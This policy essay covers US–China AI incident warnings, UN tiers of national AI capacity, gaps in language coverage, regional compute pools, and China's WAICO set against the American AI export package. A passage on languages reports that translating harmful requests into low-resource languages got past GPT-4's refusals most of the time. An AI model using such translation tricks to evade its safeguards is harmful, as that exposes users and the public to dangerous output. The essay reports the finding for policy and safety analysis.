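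A political dispute could still close the channel. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that Beijing treated the 2024 AI talks partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, somewhat like the two countries' climate dialogues. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If Chinese leaders see the AI channel as a reward for good relations, it may fail when relations are bad and misunderstandings are most dangerous. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing now to keep the channel open even if the dialogue is suspended.

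### Should rivals warn each other?

The case for sharing incident warnings between rivals rests on four premises: some AI accidents would harm both countries, early warning would reduce the harm, a warning would reveal little of military value, and each side would believe the other.

The easiest claim to support is that some accidents would harm both countries. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer worm, which American officials blamed on North Korea, hit British hospitals, an American delivery company, and Chinese universities and petrol stations within days. It spread using a hacking tool leaked from the NSA. Researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, add that small groups could use AI to develop biological weapons, which would benefit neither country. They also warn that each side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

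Concern about relative losses would justify withholding information about an AI incident only if the American government could predict which country would suffer more. Some people in Washington may see a gain in an accident that harms China twice as much as the United States, but nobody could have forecast how WannaCry would spread. Chinese retaliation for an attack that never took place would also harm Americans directly.

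The best reason to doubt that early warning would help is that an AI agent can break into many systems in minutes, while a message that has to pass through two bureaucracies and a translator may take a day. That delay is a good reason to let technical staff send warnings without waiting for ministers. But the damage from an intrusion often continues for weeks, because attackers keep stolen passwords and leave hidden ways back in. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack exploited, and organisations that had installed the patch were largely safe. A late warning can still be valuable if its main message is that the intrusion was an accident.

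The claim that warnings reveal little of military value is the weakest of the four. If American officials told Beijing that an unreleased model had broken into a well-defended network, they would reveal that American companies had a model capable of it. They might also have to disclose a flaw that the NSA exploits or that American companies have not yet fixed. Fear of Chinese theft was one reason the administration asked companies to pause their cryptographic research in 2026.

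A warning can leave out the model's design and the method of attack. The internet addresses involved, the type of system at risk and the steps that stop the intrusion would often be enough, and victims would discover some of this anyway. Even that would sometimes be too much to share, particularly when the incident involved a military system or a flaw with no fix. A realistic agreement would exclude such cases and cover commercial models, which the known escapes have involved.

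Each government would find it hard to believe the other's reports, because a government that attacks on purpose has a strong reason to call the attack an accident. A government could also send false warnings to make its rival shut down important systems. The two countries already have little trust in each other. In the same interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

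Whether a warning deserves belief depends on how willing an attacker would be to send it. Suppose Chinese officials think that an intrusion from the United States is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would send a warning with working instructions for stopping the intrusion in 80% of accidents, but in only 10% of attacks, the warning should raise their estimate of an accident from 50% to 89%:

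0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If an attacker would send the same message just as often, the estimate should stay at 50%. A bare statement that "this was an accident" proves little because anyone can send it. An attacker who sent instructions that stop the intrusion would undermine their own attack, and the recipient can test the instructions within minutes. The two sides therefore do not need general trust. A long series of unofficial talks on military AI between Tsinghua and Brookings, an American think tank, has survived periods of tension through "mutual interest, not mutual trust" (Brookings, 2026).

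The argument therefore supports a narrow channel for warnings about accidents with commercial models, with each warning containing something the recipient can check. It gives less support to a promise to report everything, which neither government would keep.

### Who would answer in Beijing

The Treasury negotiated the channel for the United States, although most of the US government's knowledge of frontier models is in the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's arrangements are less clear, and neither government has said who will operate the channel.

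Yang Tao, a director-general at the Chinese foreign ministry, co-chaired the US–China AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 with officials from the US State Department and the National Security Council, according to Geopolitechs. China also sent people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. The foreign ministry could pass on a warning about an AI incident, but it does not supervise AI companies, so it would have to ask another body for the facts.

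China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It is a network of universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its job includes representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. This makes it a natural partner for sharing test methods, but it would be a poor choice for emergencies because it is not a regulator and cannot order companies to hand over records.

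Companies have to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public, and the agency receives reports of serious cyber incidents, in some cases within an hour. Its national computer emergency team, CNCERT, already exchanges warnings about ordinary cyberattacks with foreign teams. CNCERT would be the most practical operator of the channel on the Chinese side, with the foreign ministry copied in. American officials may dislike dealing with an agency that also runs Chinese censorship, but it is the one most likely to know what happened. China would have a similar complaint about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department, because that department tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

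### A voluntary system between institutes

Several researchers propose starting with something less ambitious than a hotline. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice, without negotiated commitments. They would limit it to shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and leave out export controls, policy on open-source AI and access to American models. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, citing the stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva. Tsinghua CISS also favours starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and supports confidence-building measures for AI-enabled cyber incidents. A group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao went further at a September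 2024 meeting in Venice, calling for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would coordinate incident reporting and prepare for emergencies together.

In a voluntary and confidential version of the channel, a company could report a near miss to its own country's institute. The institute would remove the company's name, the model's design and anything useful to an attacker, then send the lesson to its counterpart. The recipient could pass it to its own developers but could not publish it or use it to justify sanctions. Each institute would also send a short notice every month, even with nothing to report, so that both stay in practice and would notice an unexpected silence.

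This would suit an escape that engineers have fully contained. The institutes would not need their presidents' approval for each message, and sharing a lesson about test environments would reveal little.

A voluntary system would miss some of the worst cases, because the companies with the most to hide would report the least. A government could also order its institute to stop exchanging information. The voluntary system would therefore have to supplement the official channel, with a firm duty to warn the other country when an ongoing incident could reach it.

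Neither route yet helps third countries. Hospitals and ministries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia use both American and Chinese models, and a warning shared only between Washington and Beijing would leave them unprotected. The September texts do not forbid either government from telling others. The simplest remedy would be a rule to publish the protective advice in any warning once both governments have acted on it, or after a few days at most.

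## What AI capacity is, and which countries lack it

Diplomats often use "capacity" to mean access to AI, the ability to build with it and the ability to govern it, although a country can have one without the others. A nurse in Malawi who asks a free chatbot about a patient's rash has access to AI. Malawi can also build with AI if engineers there can adapt an open-weight model to medical conversations in Chichewa, the most widely spoken local language. It can govern AI if the health ministry can test the adapted model, set rules for it and make clinics stop using it when it gives bad advice.

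Access to AI has spread fastest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that reports to the UN's members, estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The panel distinguishes access from adoption, which means making AI part of people's work. In India, for example, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network could treat them. In a country without eye clinics, the same software could detect the disease, but most patients would go untreated.

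According to the panel, even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to understand how fast AI is changing and adapt their rules. Poorer countries also rely on foreign models and cloud services, so they have little practical control over the safeguards.

### From "AI nascent" to "AI developers"

In July 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a way to classify countries by their AI capacity. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes five tiers.

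| Tier | Compute | Skills and use | Strategy and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Very little, with unreliable power and internet | Minimal expertise in government and business | Usually no strategy, or no clear plan to carry it out |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic equipment in universities or government institutions | A small pool of professionals; pilot projects in areas such as health and farming | Often a strategy; patchy rules |
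| 2: AI ready | Mid-scale, such as a national data centre | Stronger university courses; some start-ups | A strategy in operation; national data sets under construction |
| 3: AI-enabled | National platforms and advanced cloud services, with stable power | A skilled workforce; wide use in business and public services | Working rules for data |
| 4: AI developers | Large domestic capacity | Companies and laboratories that build foundation models | AI in all major areas of national policy |

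Guterres designed the tiers mainly to match countries with suitable finance. Countries in tiers 0 and 1 find it extremely hard to borrow from private investors, so they depend on aid, philanthropy and their own taxes. He expects most of these countries to be on the UN's lists of least developed, landlocked and small island states.

The tiers have no numerical cut-offs, so two analysts could easily place the same country differently. Many countries will also fit one tier for electricity and another for skills. The tiers progress towards building large models at home, which most countries do not need to do.

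### The minimum irreducible capacity

Guterres wants every country in tier 0 to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", the least it needs to begin. It has six components:

- skills, both to adapt existing models and to use them at work
- compute, which can be a small amount at home plus rented cloud services
- data, including data sets in local languages and on subjects such as farming
- models that the country can reuse, since building its own would cost far more
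- a national AI strategy
- collaboration with other countries

With these, a government should be able to try out AI in public services, write informed laws, keep some of its engineers from emigrating and take a real part in international negotiations. Guterres thinks a proposed Global Fund for AI could move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

He expects the minimum to be similar in scale everywhere, at least initially. That is plausible for a strategy, since a small country needs a data protection law as much as a large one, but much less so for compute and skills. Among the least developed countries, Ethiopia has well over 100 million people and dozens of languages, while Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and two main languages.

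In 2024, 59% of UN members (about 114 countries) had no national AI strategy. The share was 84% among the 44 least developed countries (37 countries) and about half among all other members. The panel's July 2026 report cites an UNCTAD finding that less than a third of developing countries had a strategy, but this covers a different group of countries and does not show a trend. The share of UN members without a strategy has probably fallen somewhat since 2024, because countries such as Kenya and Pakistan adopted strategies in 2025.

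A strategy is also weak evidence of capacity. A consultant can write one in a few months, and Guterres notes that many countries with strategies have no clear plan to carry them out.

### The scientific panel and its November brief

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 from a list that Guterres recommended. The United Nations says the choice reflects gender, geography and different levels of technological development. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve as individuals and do not have to endorse every point. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how hard it is for any such body to understand politics well enough to be useful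 to governments while staying free of their influence. The panel's next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

In November 2026, shortly before Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the panel published a brief on capacity-building. Its main message is that a country can build AI capacity without training frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists three routes: using existing AI systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. It also says a country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented compute and carefully chosen local data.

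The panel also found that data, and the rules for managing it, can be reused more than anything else a country might invest in, yet attract the least investment. A good collection of recorded Hausa speech, for example, will still be useful when today's chips and models are obsolete. Donors may prefer to fund data centres because they are easier to publicise.

UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* draws on research and practical examples from different regions, including national training programmes and shared computing. Such examples can show that an approach is possible, but not how often it fails. The panel considers the benefits of narrow, task-specific AI in health and farming well documented, but it warned in July that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. A ministry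 in a country where most people farm or trade informally should therefore treat the published gains with caution.

The panel is too optimistic when it suggests that countries can avoid many of the risks of AI by using narrow systems or adapted open models while making sure that frontier models have effective guardrails. A ministry can limit its own risks this way, but the country's citizens will still use foreign chatbots, and criminals elsewhere can use frontier models to attack its hospitals.

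### Languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI in only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations to be meaningfully included in AI, so a shortage of online text and speakers explains only part of the gap. Speakers of many neglected languages get worse results and also pay more, since companies usually charge by the token and models tend to split words in these languages into more tokens than English words.

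The panel found that models perform much worse in many under-represented languages and that their safety protections are easier to bypass in some of them. One reason is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with examples in widely used languages. So a model may understand a dangerous request in Zulu but not have learned to refuse it. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The original English requests succeeded less than 1% of the time.

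GPT-4 is long out of date, but the panel reported in July 2026 that models still produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. Scarce text cannot be the only cause, because in a joint test in 2025 the safety institutes also found weak protection against jailbreaks in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of digital text.

Tests translated from English will miss some dangers. The panel cites an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language, which a safeguard designed around American bank fraud might miss. It recommends test sets developed with native speakers. These can be inexpensive. If two people each spend three minutes grading each of 1,000 answers, the grading takes 100 hours, and running the questions through a commercial chatbot would usually cost less than $100. Writing good questions takes longer, but a country can reuse them on the next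 model. It should keep some of them secret so that they don't end up in training data.

### How compute, skills and use are distributed

The panel's figures for 2025 show how concentrated AI development is.

| | Share of world population | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable AI models produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 4% | 75% | 59 |
| China | about 17% | 15% | 35 |
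| Rest of the world | about 79% | 10% | 13 |

The compute figures cover only known clusters, so they may miss secret ones. They also count chips by location, so a chip in Virginia rented by a company in Lagos counts as American. Even so, the remaining 10% includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, which leaves very little for poor countries. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries had data centres specialised for AI, with hardly any in Africa.

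AI use is less concentrated. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14% in the Global South. The estimate relied largely on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so it may be less accurate where most people go online by phone. Differences in internet access explain a large part of the gap. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that in 2025 only 23% of people in low-income countries were online, compared with 94% in high-income ones.

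Skills are the hardest to compare. The number of people who have finished an online course is weak evidence of how many can adapt a model or find out why it failed. The panel cites a 2024 survey in which about a third of teachers said they used AI, and around 40% of those had received training. Among teachers who did not use it, the most common reason given was a lack of knowledge and skills, and many of them probably had access already.

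### A donated data centre or a strong regulator

Two imaginary countries show how much the definition of capacity matters. Country A has a donated data centre with 1,000 AI chips, but unreliable power and few engineers. Country B has no data centre, but it has a regulator with legal powers and technical staff, and its universities have built test sets in the main local languages.

Suppose country A has power 60% of the time, and its engineers have enough work for only a quarter of the chips when the power is on. The centre's 1,000 chips then do as much work as 150 running continuously. The government must still pay for cooling, repairs and security, and the chips will lose most of their value within several years. In the UN's scheme, country A might appear to be in tier 2 for compute, but it belongs in tier 0 for almost everything else.

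Even a well-run centre might not give country A much control. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a domestic firm's data centre may still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the donor also supplies the software and the only people who can repair it, the donor may keep more control than the government has.

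Country B can test a chatbot before its hospitals buy it, reject it if it gives dangerous advice in a local language, and tell the developer what to fix. Its universities can rent compute to adapt an open model. But Country B would rank near the bottom by number of chips, and it would fall short of the UN's minimum if that includes some compute inside the country.

Country B is vulnerable because others can cut off its access to AI. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to some advanced American models. It soon lifted the restrictions, but they led to calls in India for AI that foreigners could not withdraw. The panel accepts that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and national security. Country B should therefore keep one or two servers at home that can run an open-weight model for essential services.

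Still, country B is in the better position because it can rent chips within days, whereas country A would need years to train engineers and build a competent regulator. A donor would help country A more by funding reliable electricity and university posts than by providing another thousand chips. Both countries would also be easier to help if the UN scored each component separately, since a single tier doesn't show which components a country lacks.

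### National minimums and regional pools

Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies provide a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has suggested a global pool modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states share.

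Sharing is cheaper because countries rarely need all their chips at once. Suppose each of ten countries needs 100 chips on one day in ten and none on the other days. If every country buys its own, they need 1,000 chips between them, and nine-tenths sit idle on an average day. If the days on which they need chips are independent, a shared pool of 300 is enough whenever no more than three countries need it. The chance of that is about 98.7%:

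0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ + 120 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.987

The pool saves 70% of the hardware and the cost of running nine extra buildings. But in practice, members' demands are not always independent of each other. If a hurricane hit several Caribbean islands in the same week, their governments might all want to analyse satellite images at once. The host country might also put its own users first, so members would need to agree beforehand on who gets priority.

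A country also can't use a regional pool when its internet connection is down. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable, and the repair took about five weeks. Privacy rules can also limit how a country uses the pool, because some countries do not allow hospitals to send patient records abroad.

A national minimum makes sense for the people and powers each country needs of its own, including officials who can judge a contract, a regulator with authority over local companies, and speakers of local languages. Since it makes little sense for most compute, the UN could define that part of the minimum as guaranteed access to a certain number of chip-hours a year, with a small local backup. Countries that share a language, such as Swahili, could also share test sets. Guterres's scheme allows these arrangements, since he treats international collaboration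 as part of the minimum and mentions sharing compute, data and models.

### Testing and reporting as capacities

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. But the panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

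In Bridgetown, Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. He also wanted to strengthen each country's ability to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions, as 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in Bridgetown that a state that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

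Reporting an AI incident requires records, technical skill and official contacts. Suppose an AI system at a rural hospital starts recommending the wrong dose of a drug. A nurse has to notice the pattern, and the hospital needs records of what the system recommended. Someone then has to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the translation or the hospital's data. The hospital must know which office to tell, and that office must know whom to contact at the developer or in another government. Many countries lack even the basic institutions for this. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union counted 139 countries with a national team for responding to computer security incidents, which left more than 50 without one.

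Uneven detection distorts the statistics. A country that has 100 AI incidents and detects half of them reports 50, while one that has 200 and detects 5% reports 10. The second country looks five times safer although it had twice as many incidents. The OECD's news-based monitor has a similar bias because it records a larger share of incidents in countries with many technology journalists.

The World Health Organization's regulations offer a precedent for addressing a lack of capacity. They require states to report outbreaks and to build the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect them. States had until 2012 to build these, and most missed the deadline. An AI agreement that only required every country to report within 24 hours would probably do no better.

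Guterres mentions "safe experimentation" with AI when describing the minimum, but its six components don't include testing or incident reporting. They should, because a country could have all six and still have no way to discover that a system was harming people. A small country could begin with two or three engineers, some paid native speakers, a budget for access to commercial models, and a contact point that hospitals, banks and foreign governments know.

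## What the UN, China and the United States have promised poorer countries

The UN, China and the United States have all promised to help poorer countries build AI capacity. Most of the promises leave out how much help will come, who will pay for it or when it will arrive.

### Two resolutions, a compact and a declaration

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, and the United States was among its more than 140 co-sponsors. That September, world leaders agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital cooperation more broadly. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 came from a summit outside the UN but covers some of the same subjects.

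| Text | Main wording on help | Who pays | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | "Calls upon" states to cooperate with developing countries and "provide assistance" | Nobody named | None |
| Resolution 78/311 | "Encourages" states, "in particular developed countries", to "increase capacity-building cooperation" | Nobody named | A report by the Secretary-General by September 2026 |
| Global Digital Compact | Governments "emphasize the importance of increased investment" and "request" a report on ways to pay | Mainly "the private sector and philanthropy" | The report by September 2025 |
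| New Delhi Declaration | Governments "take note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI | Nobody named | None |

China led the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), whose draft has 15 operative paragraphs. Six begin with "calls upon" and five with "encourages", both of which are requests. Under the draft, technology transfer should take place "on mutually agreed terms", so owners can refuse terms they dislike. UN agencies should help "within their respective mandates and resources", which means without extra money. Only the last paragraph gives anyone a task with a deadline, requesting that the Secretary-General report on the difficulties developing countries face, again "within existing resources".

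The American-led resolution encourages ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and AI incidents, which the Chinese-led one does not cover. The Chinese-led resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which probably refers to American limits on chip sales to China. The United States co-sponsored it anyway and kept the limits.

In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. He submitted his report in July 2025, and the United Nations' tracking page for this part of the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks the step as completed. The report raised no money. The governments also looked to companies and philanthropists for most of the investment, though these had no obligations under the Compact.

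In the New Delhi Declaration, governments took note of a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to basic resources such as compute and data. Taking note of a charter does not mean endorsing it.

### The Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is open to all 193 member states. Governments use it to discuss cooperation, compare experience and consider gaps in capacity, and the two co-chairs then write a summary. It places no new obligations on governments. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that the UN is not discussing an AI treaty, and he thinks it has done little of substance on AI regulation.

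That criticism is somewhat harsh, because the Dialogue is open to the 118 countries that had taken part in none of the main efforts outside the UN, though taking part does not give them money to hire engineers. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly is due to review the Compact in the session that begins that September. The review would be a natural time for governments to replace the word "encourages" with a specific amount of money.

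### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has set up its own organisation, WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories and records that Guterres attended. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

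*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists the first 37 countries in WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Together they have about 40% of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. SESEC cites a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half. WAICO does not yet include most of the countries that need help most. Only 11 of the 44 countries classed as least developed at the start of 2026 are on the list, and Cuba and Dominica are the only small island developing states.

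According to Magliveras's analysis of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation in a "non-discriminatory" environment, narrow the gap in access, and address risks collectively. It is supposed to match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, strengthen cooperation on capacity-building, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It will also encourage open-source AI and work with the UN.

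A Council of the member states takes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve its membership. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a valid meeting needs at least 26, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight. China has no veto under these rules, but it will have more influence than its single vote gives it, because it hosts the headquarters and will probably contribute the most money.

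The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry described China as the first country to do so. No other country is known to have followed, so the treaty is not yet in force. Magliveras worries that in an organisation of three, two members could hold a meeting and one could pass a decision alone. One member could do so only if the other abstained, since two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. But he is right that the low threshold carries a risk, because two or three governments could write the financial rules and choose the leadership before the other 35 have a vote.

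### What WAICO will cost, and what it requires

WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates mail between countries. The union has ten classes, plus a special class for the least developed countries. A country in the top class pays 100 times as much as one in the special class, so poor members would pay little under a similar scale. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the donor does not distort the organisation's aims. It can also earn revenue from its projects, perhaps by charging for services.

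None of the provisions that Magliveras describes sets a budget or requires richer members to pay for poorer members' chips or training. A government that ratifies the agreement does not know how much it will have to pay or how much help it will receive, although a poor country will probably pay little.

WAICO's agreement is also weak on sharing safety information. Its most relevant function is to "share best practices". Nothing on Magliveras's list requires members to report an incident, a dangerous test result or a flaw in a model, whereas the Council of Europe's convention says that its parties "shall" exchange some information. WAICO's members could agree on such a duty later, since addressing risks is one of their stated purposes, but China does not seem eager to propose one. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported that membership would impose no unnecessary constraints on any country's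 AI development.

The same report lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is building capacity through training, policy exchanges, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is matching supply with demand, which includes "AI+", China's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The third is supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact.

The most specific promise came from President Xi the day after the signing. He pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fortune (2026) reports that he also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather. Unlike any of the UN texts, the training pledge specifies how many places there will be, who will pay and by when. But it is small, since 1,000 places a year comes to about eight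 for each of some 130 developing countries. How much it helps them also depends on what counts as a place, because a week's seminar and a year at a university teach very different skills.

Some of this work was already under way. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a group of 80 countries and UN bodies, led by China and Zambia, that already holds seminars on AI capacity. China also has an AI cooperation centre with Laos and another for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the researcher Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a "container" for what China was already doing with individual countries. That seems right so far, since the new elements, a permanent staff and a vote for every member, have to wait for two more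 ratifications.

### The American package

The Trump administration would rather sell AI to other countries than support it through the UN. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of American companies to assemble "full-stack" packages for export. Each package includes chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as farming or health care. Each group has to name the countries it wants to sell to. The US government can then support the group with loans, guarantees, investment and diplomacy.

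In New Delhi, the White House added a plan to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages. It also announced a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps whose volunteers would help use AI in public services. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described the aim there as making sure "the world uses the American AI stack."

The customer pays for the package, perhaps with borrowed money. This may suit Indonesia or Kenya, but Guterres found that borrowing is extremely hard for countries in his two lowest tiers. An exporter also has little reason to offer Chad a package when it could sell a much larger one to Saudi Arabia. The volunteers could do more for the poorest countries, since advice is cheap to provide and these countries often lack skills.

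The United States rejects global governance of AI for several reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would not accept centralised control by international bodies, and he has argued that bureaucracy would hold back the benefits of AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which the American delegate called an overreach.

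The complaint about standards has some basis. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union. Many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt the union's standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. But a government that leaves such bodies gives up its chance to object. Basu notes that the United States has cut its own cyber diplomacy and withdrew at the start of 2026 from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries strengthen their cybersecurity.

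The bodies the UN has created give little reason to fear centralised control. The panel writes reports, the Dialogue holds discussions, and neither can restrict American companies. The United States may be worried about what these bodies could become, but it could address that by taking part and opposing any new powers, as it often does elsewhere in the UN.

### How help could create dependence

Critics of China's offers think that accepting them will make poorer countries less independent. Basu observes that Huawei and other Chinese companies are critical to the AI infrastructure of several countries in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use the technology. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, is more concerned about institutions, arguing in the CEIAS collection that whoever trains officials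 and sets technical standards gradually shapes what everyone else accepts as good practice. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and equipment that countries adopt than through documents.

The process can happen without any pressure. Suppose a ministry sends its engineers on a free course in using Huawei's chips and software. The ministry then asks for compatible equipment in its next tender, because its staff know how to run it. A few years later, its data and procedures all fit one company's products, and switching to a rival is expensive.

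The cost of switching suppliers determines how much power the current supplier has. Suppose a supplier charges a ministry $1 million a year, a rival would charge the same, and switching would cost $2 million once. Over five years, the ministry would spend $7 million if it switched, $5 million in fees and $2 million for the move. The current supplier can therefore raise its price to almost $1.4 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. If the contract lets the ministry take its data away in a common format, and switching costs only $500,000, that limit falls to $1.1 million. Switching costs also affect political demands, because a government can more easily refuse them if it would cost little to change suppliers.

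### The members' reply

WAICO's members can answer that they are free to choose their partners. According to Xinhua, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Indonesia, Brazil and Serbia also have close ties to Western countries and are unlikely to give them up for a few training courses.

Another reply is that Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones, as Basu himself accepts. A clinic that can't afford anything else gains little from a warning about dependence. But the cheaper system may also be less safe. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and she suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

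Members also want a say in the rules. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, welcomes WAICO as a step towards rules that consider countries still building their digital capacity. Six of the body's members had signed. Their point is fair, because most of these countries did not help write the G7's or the OECD's principles. Still, a vote on a technical standard gives a government little influence if it has no one who can judge the proposal, and China will usually have written the first draft.

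In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later 28 countries other than China signed the agreement, so he underestimated its appeal. Because signing required almost nothing of them, ratification will be a better sign of how much they want the organisation.

### The same test for both suppliers

Dependence is a risk with any foreign supplier, so the American offer deserves the same questions as the Chinese one.

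| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Has it cut off foreign customers? | No well-known case in AI, but it restricted rare-earth exports during its 2025 trade dispute with Washington | Yes. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks |
| Can customers carry on without the supplier? | Often with open-weight models, less easily with Huawei equipment | Rarely with the leading models, which are closed |
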